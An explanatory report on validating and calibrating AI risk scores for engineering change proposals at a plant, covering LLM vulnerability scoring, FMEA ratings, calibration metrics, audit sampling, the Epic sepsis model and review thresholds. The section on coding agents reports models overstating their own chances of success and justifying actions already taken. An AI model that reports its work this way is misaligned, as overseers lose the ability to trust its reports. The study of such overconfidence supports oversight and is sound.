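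Disagreement between experts limits what a comparison with them can show. Suppose two engineers each classify 80% of proposals correctly as high or low risk and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on only 68% of proposals. A perfect scorer would agree with either engineer 80% of the time, so it would appear to be wrong on one proposal in five. It would agree with the majority view of three such engineers about 90% of the time.

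Adding engineers to a panel won't help if they all lack the relevant knowledge. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) gave questions about industrial maintenance to nine people, most of whom had little specialist experience. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.40. All nine gave wrong answers to each of 12 questions that the people who wrote the underlying rules considered entry-level. On five of those 12, at least three-quarters of the 29 language models tested chose the right answer. If the plant used a panel like this as its standard, it would mark some of a model's correct answers as wrong.

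### Language models on CVSS and SSVC

In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to answer the eight CVSS questions for more than 31,000 published flaws, using only the written description of each flaw. The researchers compared the models' answers with the published ones and with a majority-class baseline, which always gives the most common answer.

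| Question | Baseline | Weakest model | GPT-5 | Share of baseline errors GPT-5 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | 83.9% | 77.7% | 84.7% | 5% |
| Attack vector | 72.7% | 79.0% | 88.0% | 56% |
| Privileges required | 49.5% | 58.5% | 71.6% | 44% |
| User interaction | 63.3% | 75.2% | 89.0% | 70% |
| Scope | 67.8% | 69.5% | 76.7% | 27% |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 56.5% | 76.1% | 56% |
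| Integrity | 37.3% | 55.7% | 78.1% | 65% |
| Availability | 39.7% | 51.1% | 68.0% | 47% |

The accuracy column is misleading without a baseline. GPT-5 scored 84.7% on attack complexity, one of its best results, but a program that always answered "low" would have scored 83.9%. The other five models scored lower than that program. GPT-5's 78.1% on integrity is a much better result, because the baseline was only 37.3%.

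A CVSS score needs all eight answers. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would get all eight right for only about 15% of flaws. The true share is probably higher, because some answers tend to occur together. Even one error can move a score below the common cut-off of 7.0. The flaw in the plant's control server scores 7.5 when the loss of availability is high, but 5.3 if a model rates that loss low.

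Using several models helped very little. All six models gave the wrong answer on availability for 28.7% of flaws. Jafarikhah and colleagues trained a program to combine the six answers, which raised average accuracy from 78.55% to 79.54%. They blame descriptions that leave out necessary facts, which another model can't supply.

The published answers are also human judgments, so some answers counted as model errors may be right and the database wrong. This is especially likely for scope, on which the CVSS users split 60 to 40.

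A model may also remember the published score instead of working it out. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers added each flaw's public identification number, because the models could recall the matching record, so the researchers left the numbers out of the main test. *Can LLMs Classify CVEs?* (Marchiori, Donadel and Conti, 2025) had included them, according to Jafarikhah and colleagues. Even so, smaller programs trained on labelled examples beat the language models in that study on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Such programs may not help a plant with few examples to train them on. In *AutoCVSS*, Sanvito, Arriciati and colleagues (2025) found that language models are most useful where labelled data is scarce, and the only workable option where there is none.

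SSVC is used to make a decision for a particular organisation, which brings it closer to the plant's problem. Al Haddad and colleagues tested four models on 384 flaws, with twelve ways of writing the prompt and three runs of each. They described three imaginary organisations to the models: a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre. The highest F1 on any one question was 0.79, which Gemini achieved when judging whether attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

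All four models recommended action that was too urgent more often than action that was not urgent enough. For three of them, overly urgent recommendations outnumbered correct ones. Gemini was the exception, with about 22,200 correct recommendations and 11,900 that were too urgent. It made the most correct recommendations, but DeepSeek had the best agreement after correcting for chance and was the only model whose weighted kappa reached the "fair" band. The models were already old or small by late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

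### Failure analysis and estimates of cyber risk

Younus and colleagues' review presents AI as a way to automate parts of FMEA, including deciding which failures matter most. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* compares average ratings from language models and an expert team for the same 79 possible failures, and the results suggest that a model's ratings need adjusting before they are used this way.

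| | Language models | Expert team |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection difficulty | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

The models and experts roughly agreed about how often failures would happen, but the models rated the failures much more serious and harder to detect. Multiplying the ratings made the models' average RPN three times as high as the experts'. With a threshold of 100 set for human ratings, a failure with the models' average RPN would be escalated, while one with the experts' average would be far below the threshold. The plant could move the threshold to correct a constant difference, but not to correct a wrong ranking, and the averages don't show whether the models and experts ranked the 79 failures in the same order.

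Language models don't always overestimate risk. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help attackers in one scenario. The experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The researchers also told language models to act as experts and answer similar questions.

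The models' estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, were close to the experts'. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage in dollars, the models' estimates of AI's effect were often much smaller than the experts'. Their estimates of total risk were therefore lower too, and the gap widened as the AI systems in the scenario became capable of harder tasks. Probabilities must be between 0 and 1, which limits how far apart two estimates can be. The experts also disagreed with each other far more about quantities than about probabilities.

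The models gave narrower ranges of uncertainty than the experts, especially for more capable AI. The models may have been better informed, but nobody yet knows the true values, and the human experts found the same questions hard. Simulated experts produced by one model may also share its mistakes. If the plant escalates proposals whose risk is uncertain, some of them would not be escalated if the ranges were too narrow. Before using a model's ranges this way, the plant should compare them with the spread of its own engineers' estimates.

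The models' scores were too high in the SSVC and FMEA tests and too low in this one, so the plant can't apply a standard correction. It has to measure the difference between model and expert scores on its own proposals, using its own scale.

### How much a model's ratings change

Haldar and Hockenmaier had three openly available models judge the same texts three times with the same prompt. When the task was to judge whether a summary matched its source article, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. Many researchers look for an alpha of at least 0.8. When the task was to choose the better of two chatbot conversations or call a tie, Qwen 3 was again the most consistent, but it gave the same answer in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

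Numerical ratings also vary when a model repeats them. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings for each answer, and at least one rating in five differed from the score the model gave most often. When GPT-4o examined websites twice for usability problems in *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025), its severity ratings varied more than its decisions about whether a problem existed.

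Averages over many items hide this variation. *MÖVE* (2026) had one model judge 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were at most 0.021 wide, narrow enough to separate strong systems from weak ones but not to separate close competitors. The plant acts on individual proposals, so a stable average would not help much if the score for the tank alarm varied by 30 points.

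One simple way to reduce variation between runs is to score each proposal several times and take the majority or average. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary test, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Another is to switch off the randomness in how the model chooses its words. This lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the usual variation between runs, although Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it does reduce accuracy.

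Even with randomness switched off, a model's scores can still depend on wording. It might give the tank proposal 55 every time with one phrasing and 25 every time with another. Jafarikhah and colleagues describe an earlier test by Ullah and colleagues in which minor changes to program code disrupted the reasoning of language models looking for security flaws.

Rewording the marking instructions can also change which models are stricter. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, published the test plan before collecting any data and had twelve models mark 2,377 school essays. He then reworded the instructions for eleven of the models and checked whether their order from strictest to most lenient changed. About 52 of the 55 possible pairs of models stayed in the same order in Portuguese, compared with about 43 in English.

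Changing the model affected marks more than repeating a run did. Nine of the twelve models met Sunkavalli's consistency standard after one run, and the other three needed two. But all five version changes he tested shifted the average mark. The largest shift, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, lowered marks by 133 points out of 1,000. A comparable drop of 13 points on the plant's scale could move an unchanged design proposal from 75 to 62, which would send it to the process engineer instead of the outside reviewers.

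The plant can detect such shifts by scoring a fixed set of proposals under both versions before it switches. Sunkavalli calculated that 20 essays would have given at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points out of 1,000, would have taken about 100 essays. The provider withdrew access to one of the models during the study, so the plant may not be able to keep an old version until the new one passes.

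Sunkavalli's study is a single-author preprint about essays, so its figures may not apply to engineering. The test would be easy to repeat at the plant.

### Repeatable scores can be wrong

If a scorer gives the tank alarm 20 on every run, it is perfectly repeatable and will release the change every time, even if 20 is too low. Averaging a hundred runs would still give 20, because averaging reduces random variation but not an error that every run shares.

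Sunkavalli's results show how large a common error can be. The twelve models had similar correlations with human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56, yet their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, so it doesn't change if one marker takes 200 points off every essay. But that difference can greatly change which scores cross a fixed threshold. The plant should therefore report the average gap between the scorer and its experts alongside any correlation or kappa.

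Subtracting the average gap removes only part of the error. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human marks to correct each model's average, which reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. For one of the strictest models, with a pass mark of 600, the correction reduced the share of all essays that wrongly failed, judged by the human marks, from 56% to 10%. But it raised the share that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so the model still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. At the plant, the same kind of correction could reduce unnecessary reviews but let more hazards through, so the engineers should count both kinds of error before and after making it.

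Another common error is letting one general impression affect several ratings. If a proposal looks dangerous, a model might overrate its severity, likelihood and detection difficulty. Sunkavalli asked six cheaper models to rate each quality of an essay in a separate request instead of all at once, which roughly halved the unexplained similarity between the ratings. The plant could do the same with its three ratings, but this would triple the number of requests.

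Close agreement with experts would be better evidence than repeatability, but experts can all overlook the same problem. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, hospital teams used FMEA to study how two antibiotics were given to patients. Their scores did not correlate significantly with scores from the hospital's incident reports. The teams also left out missed doses, the failure that staff reported most often, and a model trained to match the teams perfectly would have made the same omission.

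## Checking scores against what actually goes wrong

To find the errors that a scorer shares with the plant's experts, the plant has to compare the scores with what happened to the proposals afterwards. This comparison mainly tests whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that harm occurs as often as they imply. Of 100 proposals given a 30% chance of being hazardous, about 30 should turn out to be hazardous.

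### When a score is a probability

Suppose the plant's staff read the 0-to-100 score as a percentage chance of a hazard, and later find out which of last year's 10,000 proposals were hazardous. The figures below are invented, but they fit the earlier example, in which the scorer flagged 123 proposals, 83 of them hazardous.

| Score | Proposals | Average score | Hazards predicted | Hazards observed | Observed rate |
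|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 9,000 | 2 | 180 | 5 | 0.06% |
| 10–29 | 877 | 20 | 175 | 12 | 1.4% |
| 30–69 | 73 | 50 | 37 | 38 | 52% |
| 70–100 | 50 | 80 | 40 | 45 | 90% |
| Total | 10,000 | | 432 | 100 | 1% |

Higher score bands have higher hazard rates, so the scores are good enough for deciding what an engineer reads first. But the low scores greatly overstate the probability of a hazard. A score of 20 corresponds to a hazard rate of 1.4%, and a manager who added up the scores below 30 as percentages would think the plant had released 355 hazards instead of 17.

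A rating of 80 out of 100 can be read as a probability only after someone has checked it against outcomes. In this table, a rating of 80 corresponds to a probability of 90%, but at another plant it might correspond to 10%.

A percentile only ranks a proposal against others, so percentiles average about 50 however hazardous the proposals are. If staff at the plant read them as probabilities, they would expect 5,000 hazards every year.

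### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The plant takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed rate in each band, then averages the gaps, weighting each by its band's share of the proposals.

ECE = sum over bands of (band's share of proposals) × |average stated probability − observed rate|

For the table, this comes to 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. The low bands dominate this average because they contain almost all the proposals, so it can hide a large error in the top band, which has a weight of only 0.5%. If none of the top band's 50 proposals had been hazardous, a score of 80 would have been badly wrong, but the band would have added only 0.004 to the ECE. The plant therefore needs to check the gap in each band as well as the average.

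The ECE also depends on where the bands begin and end, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*. If the scores are split evenly between two bands, and are 10 points too high in one and 10 points too low in the other, the ECE is 0.10. Merging the two bands reduces it to zero, even though the scores stay the same.

A useless scorer can also have a perfect ECE. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model has no calibration error if it always gives a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. If 1% of the plant's proposals were hazardous, a scorer that gave every proposal a 1% chance of being hazardous would have an ECE of zero but wouldn't help anyone choose which to review.

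The Brier score avoids both problems. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a hazardous proposal and 0 for a harmless one.

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A hazardous proposal given a probability of 80% adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total before averaging, and one given 2% adds 0.96. If every proposal in the table received its band's average score, the Brier score would be 0.0074. The scorer that always assigns 1% would get 0.0099, so the Brier score correctly ranks it as worse.

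A Brier score means little without a baseline. On the four-choice questions in *ConfidenceBench*, a model that guesses at random and states 25% confidence gets 0.1875. At the plant, where hazards are rare, a scorer could get 0.0099 by giving every proposal the same score without reading any of them. A product advertised with a Brier score of 0.01 would therefore be no more useful to the plant than a constant score.

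### Recalibrating a score

If a scorer ranks proposals well but states the wrong probabilities, the plant can convert its scores using past results. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Fitted to the four bands in the table, the curve is roughly:

Probability of a hazard = 1 / (1 + e^(7.24 − 0.14 × score))

The curve turns average scores of 2, 20, 50 and 80 into hazard probabilities of 0.1%, 1.2%, 44% and 98%. The observed rates were 0.06%, 1.4%, 52% and 90%, so the curve is close but not exact. It converts the tank alarm's score of 55 to a 61% chance of a hazard, and the plant's existing thresholds of 30 and 70 to about 5% and 93%.

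Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It starts from the observed rates and merges neighbouring groups wherever a higher-scoring group turned out safer. If 100 proposals had a hazard rate of 6% and the next 100 up the scale had a rate of 4%, all 200 would get 5%. The rates in the table already rise from band to band, so isotonic regression would use them unchanged. This fits the past data better than the curve does, but it also fits chance variation. The lowest band's rate depends on five hazards, and three or eight could easily have occurred instead. With so few hazards, Platt scaling is usually the safer choice.

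As with the scorer, the plant should fit the conversion on older proposals and test it on newer ones. If the scorer ranks a less dangerous proposal above a more dangerous one, neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression will correct the order, so the plant would catch no more hazards than before with the same number of reviews.

One curve may not suit every kind of proposal. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that a single Platt curve brought the ECE below 0.08 on tasks about bugs and security flaws, but generally left it above 0.14 on a third kind of code revision. Fitting separate curves to clusters of similar cases improved calibration on the bug tasks for every model tested. The plant might want one curve for control software and another for piping, but each would then be fitted to only part of the hundred hazards a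 year.

### Do language models know when they are wrong?

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from coding agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model then inspected that model's finished changes and estimated the chance that each one worked.

| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate |
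|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were also poor at separating good changes from bad ones. The area under the curve (AUC) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58.

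Platt scaling cut the GPT model's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But if a reviewer can barely distinguish success from failure, its calibrated probabilities should be near the 35% average for most changes. Those estimates would be correct on average but almost no help in choosing which changes to read.

Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate improved the estimates for some of the models. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line change an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information and gave the change a 25% chance, and it did fail. For Claude, this instruction lowered the ECE from 0.37 to 0.24 and raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.64, although the rise in AUC could be due to chance. For GPT, it lowered the estimates for good and bad changes about equally, which Platt scaling could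 also do.

Asking several models may not solve the problem for a plant. For 87% of tasks, all three models agreed before any work began on whether the task would succeed. Nearly all of these shared predictions were for success, and only 13% were right.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that agents are consistently overconfident, and suggests that they tend to justify actions they have already committed to. It is more positive about ranking, concluding that the estimates are useful for ordering cases but need recalibration before anyone treats them as probabilities. Together, the two papers suggest that a plant can't assume even the ranking works without testing it on the plant's own proposals.

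*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) found that models were most overconfident on the tasks they got wrong most often. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97% on tasks where their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern within one set of questions. Models were underconfident on the easiest questions, stating 80.5% confidence when they were right 92.0% of the time, but became overconfident as the questions got harder. A correction fitted to routine alarm settings could therefore leave the risk score for an unusual pipe layout far too low.

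Models built for safety decisions can also be miscalibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares models that classify requests and replies as harmful or harmless. Ten existing models had expected calibration errors between 9.5 and 25.8 percentage points. The paper's own model had the lowest error, at 8.75 points, but other researchers should replicate that result.

Good calibration is possible on some tasks. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test of 15 models, the best two had a Brier score of 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. The questions covered spatial puzzles, arithmetic, quotations and unknowable facts, so the ranking may not hold for engineering drawings. Companies have also released newer models since most of these tests.

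Nobody appears to have published a calibration study of AI risk scores in physical design. *SAFARI* (2026), the closest in subject, tests language models on hazard analyses from real car-industry projects, including ratings of severity, exposure and controllability. Two safety engineers reviewed each reference answer independently and a senior engineer settled disagreements, which is more careful than much of the work on FMEA. But the reference answers are still expert judgments, so a model could match them all without anyone knowing how often the hazards occur. The paper's "calibration phase" trained the engineers who checked the answers.

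*A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) uses ECE, but to diagnose faults in machines rather than to rate unbuilt designs. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing language models that give industrial advice, argues that calibration should be one of the main results, because people may trust a confident wrong answer and ignore a hesitant correct one. The plant would have to produce its own evidence of calibration. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers from their cyber-risk estimates to make decisions, and the same caution is sensible for a piping score until the plant has that evidence.

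### How much a clean record proves

Safety tests often report a single percentage with no range of uncertainty, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). The range matters most when failures are rare or the test is small.

Suppose the plant gives its scorer 300 hazardous proposals and it flags them all. The true miss rate could still be about 1%. A scorer that misses 1% of hazards flags each one with probability 0.99, so its chance of flagging 300 in a row is:

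0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

That is just under 5%, so at 95% confidence the test rules out miss rates above roughly 1% but nothing lower. Dividing 3 by the number of cases without a miss gives approximately the same limit. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the plant would need about 3,000 hazardous proposals without a miss, which would take 30 years at its present rate.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If an engineer wrote 30 hazards and had a program reword each one ten times, the scorer might handle all ten versions the same way. The test would then be little more informative than one with 30 cases, and a perfect result would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 9.5%.

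The same reasoning produces the range for the 17% miss rate on Anthropic's 52 real cases. Anthropic doesn't give the number of misses, but 9 out of 52 is the only count that rounds to 17%. A true miss rate p is plausible if 9 misses in 52 would not be surprising, which at 95% confidence means:

|9/52 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / 52)

Rates between about 9% and 30% satisfy this. Anthropic's false-alarm rate is far more certain, since 0.4% of 10,000 actions gives a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%. Harmless examples are easy to collect, so a company can usually measure its scorer's false-alarm rate much more precisely than its miss rate.

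The plant would need about 217 hazardous cases to estimate a 17% miss rate to within 5 percentage points. It has 100 a year and doesn't identify all of them.

### Hazards among the released proposals

When the process engineer reviews a flagged proposal, she records whether it was hazardous, and the plant can use that label to check the score. A released proposal gets a label only if something goes wrong and somebody traces the failure back to it. In the plant example, the 17 missed hazards are unnoticed among 9,877 released proposals. If the plant counted only the hazards it knew about, it would report a catch rate of 100%.

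The remedy is to choose some released proposals at random and review them as carefully as the flagged ones. But rare hazards make this slow. If the plant audits 500 of the 9,877, the average number of hazards in the sample is 0.86, and the chance that it includes any at all is:

1 − (1 − 500/9,877)¹⁷ ≈ 59%

The audit takes 250 hours at half an hour per item, and has about a 40% chance of including no hazard. The plant would have to audit about 1,600 items for a 95% chance of including at least one.

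If an audit of 500 proposals finds no hazards, then by the same arithmetic as before, the hazard rate among released proposals is probably below 0.6%, or no more than about 59 hazards. The scorer caught 83 hazards, so its catch rate is probably at least 58%. This would let the plant rule out a terrible scorer, but not tell whether the scorer is adequate or excellent.

The plant can learn more from the same 500 reviews by concentrating them where hazards are more likely. In the table at the start of this section, the 877 proposals that scored 10 to 29 contain 12 of the 17 missed hazards. If auditors took 400 proposals at random from that band and 100 from the 9,000 below it, they could expect to include five or six hazards instead of fewer than one. They would have to weight each hazard found in the upper band as about 2.2 hazards and each one found in the lower band as 90. The estimate would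 still be very uncertain, because finding a single hazard in the lower band would raise it by 90. But if auditors skipped that band, they would miss any hazards in the proposals with the lowest scores.

Drawings within each band have to be selected at random. An engineer who picks the ones that look suspicious will probably find more hazards, which is useful for safety, but nobody could then calculate how many remain.

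### When people act on the score

Reviewed proposals cause a different problem, because review can prevent the hazards being scored. The process engineer refused to raise the tank's alarm level, so that change never caused an overflow. If the plant checks scores against actual overflows, the score of 55 will look too high, and the scorer will appear less accurate as engineers get better at stopping hazards.

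*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a medical model is well calibrated both before doctors use it and while they use it to choose treatments, it has changed nothing and is useless for those decisions. If a warning is useful, its prediction should become less accurate once people act on it.

The reverse can also happen. In one of their examples, a hospital uses predicted survival to decide which cancer patients get radiotherapy, and stops giving it to patients with fast-growing tumours because they tend to die sooner. Those tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose it are the ones it would have helped. More of them die, as the model predicted, so its measured accuracy improves. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon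 (2026) describe the general problem that actions taken in response to a prediction alter the labels used to evaluate it.

For the plant, the label should describe the proposal as the assistant submitted it, so the tank alarm proposal counts as hazardous even though it never went live. This makes the label depend on an engineer's judgment again. For control software, the plant can get a better label by running refused changes in a simulator and checking whether the simulated tank overflows.

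### The Epic sepsis score

Hospitals learned many of these lessons from a score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems, released a model that rates each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* reports a claimed AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

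Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospitals, counting an alert whenever a score reached 6. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63 and poor calibration.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total hospital stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
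| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of stays. About 12% of stays with an alert involved sepsis, compared with 5.4% of those without one, so a patient without an alert was only slightly less likely than average to have sepsis. The model identified only 183 sepsis cases that doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about which cases to label as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. A plant and the seller of a risk scorer could disagree about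 its accuracy in a similar way if the seller counted insurance claims as failures and the plant counted leaks.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults, in which the model looked accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. By then, doctors already suspected sepsis. The plant's scorer could look accurate for the same reason if its input included a note that an engineer had ordered an extra pressure test, so any check should use only what was on file when the assistant made the proposal.

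Epic released a new version in 2022 that defined sepsis by clinical signs. The company said this definition hadn't existed when it built the first model, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Hospitals could also fit the new model to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had all done this. They found the cutoff score that caught 60% of cases at each health system.

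| Health system | Score needed | AUC | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its AUC was in line with Epic's own figures. But the same score meant different things at different sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, even though each health system had fitted the model to its own patients. A plant that buys a scorer can't assume another plant's thresholds will work, either.

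The results also depend on what counts as a correct prediction. The table counts one if any score during a visit crosses the threshold before sepsis begins. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each score predicted sepsis within four hours, Michigan's AUC fell to 0.75, and staff would have had to evaluate 69 alerts to find one true case. If the plant's scorer rates every draft of a drawing, the plant must also choose whether to evaluate each score separately or all of a drawing's scores together.

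Even the 60% overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught, because the study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan, those patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases. The definition also required doctors to have ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so a case that nobody recognised or treated was not counted. The plant has the same missing-label problem, and its statistics would omit the 17 unnoticed hazards.

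By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

### Keeping the score calibrated after a change

A score can lose its accuracy over time, which engineers call drift. Mayo Clinic Platform cites an analysis by the news outlet STAT that found the original Epic model's predictive value had dropped significantly.

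Calibration can drift even if nobody changes the scorer. Suppose the plant replaces its design assistant with a better one, and the base rate of hazardous proposals falls from 1% to 0.1%. If hazardous and harmless proposals otherwise look the same as before, the odds of a hazard at every score fall about tenfold. A score of 55, which used to mean a 61% chance of a hazard, would now mean about 14%. The plant's calibration curve would be badly out of date, although the scorer would still rank proposals as well as before.

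Changing the scorer can also change its calibration, and a newer version isn't always better. *Safety Reconstructed* found an ECE of 12.7 percentage points for Llama Guard 4, up from 9.5 for Llama Guard 3. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, one of Google's most recent models had a Brier score of 0.367, the worst of the 15 models tested, which included some from Google's previous generation.

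*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* discusses control charts, a method from manufacturing, for detecting such changes. The plant's scorer flags 123 proposals a year, or about 10 a month. If flags arrive at random, the monthly count should rarely differ from the average by more than three times the square root of that average, so 20 or more flags in one month would justify an investigation. A fall is harder to detect, because even a month with two flags could be due to chance. Over a quarter, the expected count is about 31 and the normal range is roughly 14 to 47, so the plant would notice if flags fell by more than half.

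The number of flags can rise because proposals are riskier or because the scorer is stricter. Rescoring the fixed set of old proposals distinguishes these causes. If those proposals get the same scores as before, the change in the count comes from the new proposals.

Outcomes can take years to appear, so people usually monitor something that happens sooner. The same paper suggests that a model built to predict 30-day survival could be checked against survival at five days. For piping, failed pressure tests could be the early sign.

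When the plant installs a new version of the scorer, it has no outcomes for that version yet. It can fit a temporary calibration curve to old proposals with known labels, but it has to correct for the hazards it deliberately added to that set, which would otherwise make the probabilities too high, as resampling did for Meta's scores. Random audits are most valuable in the first few months after a change, because a new scorer may miss hazards that the old one caught.

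## Setting the thresholds between tiers

If the plant has calibrated its scores, it knows roughly how likely a proposal with a given score is to be hazardous. To set a threshold, it also has to decide how high that probability must be before a review is worth the money. That depends on what a hazard would cost, what a review costs and how good the reviewer is.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a proposal is hazardous, L the loss if a hazardous proposal goes live, c the cost of a review and r the reviewer's catch rate. Reviewers miss some hazards, so a reviewed proposal still carries an expected loss of p × (1 − r) × L. The expected costs are:

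Release: p × L
Review: c + p × (1 − r) × L

Review is cheaper when p × r × L is more than c, which means:

p > c / (r × L)

Suppose a review costs 500 euros including the delay, a hazard costs 1 million euros, and the reviewer catches 80% of hazards. The cut-off for review is then a hazard probability of 500 / 800,000, or 1 in 1,600, so the plant should review even a proposal that is 99.9% likely to be harmless.

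*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses a simpler version in which the reviewer never makes mistakes. A 30% chance of a fault then justifies a review that costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not one that costs 40%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a banking example in which it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

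A worse reviewer raises the cut-off, because each review prevents less harm. In a trial by Anthropic, human testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the cut-off would be about 1 in 270. The plant would do better to improve its reviews than to use the higher cut-off to release more proposals.

The rule also leaves out the cost of wrongly rejecting harmless proposals. If the process engineer rejects 5% of them and each rejection costs 10,000 euros, reviewing a harmless proposal costs another 500 euros on average, and the cut-off doubles to about 1 in 800. Elkan warns that people often measure such costs from different starting points. A well-known set of German loan data, for example, assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. The plant would make a similar mistake if it counted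 a proposal's savings both as a benefit of releasing it and as a cost of refusing it.

One cut-off can't suit every proposal, as Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, concludes from a similar formula. With the same reviewer and the same 500-euro review, the cut-off depends on the size of the loss:

| Loss if a hazard goes live | Review if the probability is above |
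|---|---|
| 2,000 euros | 31% |
| 50,000 euros | 1 in 80 |
| 1 million euros | 1 in 1,600 |
| 100 million euros | 1 in 160,000 |

The plant can also use the formula to check an existing threshold. Its lower threshold of 30 corresponds to about a 5% chance of a hazard on the calibration curve fitted earlier. That threshold would be right if a hazard cost 500 / (0.8 × 0.05) = 12,500 euros, but an overflowing chemical tank would probably cost much more.

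The same check works on the 0.2 threshold that Kurup and colleagues chose at Amazon by maximising F1. If their scores were true probabilities and reviewers were perfect, 0.2 would suit a team for which a missed incident cost only five times as much as a review. But the scores probably aren't true probabilities. If they were, the threshold that maximises F1 would be half the F1 it achieves (Muric and Minton, 2026, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*), or about 0.42 for the Amazon scorer.

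### Two settings for the plant's scorer

The table below compares the cost of the plant's current setting with that of a looser one, equivalent to using only the first stage of Anthropic's classifier. The error rates come from a coding agent and only illustrate what a plant might see.

| | Current setting | Looser setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous proposals flagged | 83 | 93 | 10 |
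| Harmless proposals flagged | 40 | 842 | 802 |
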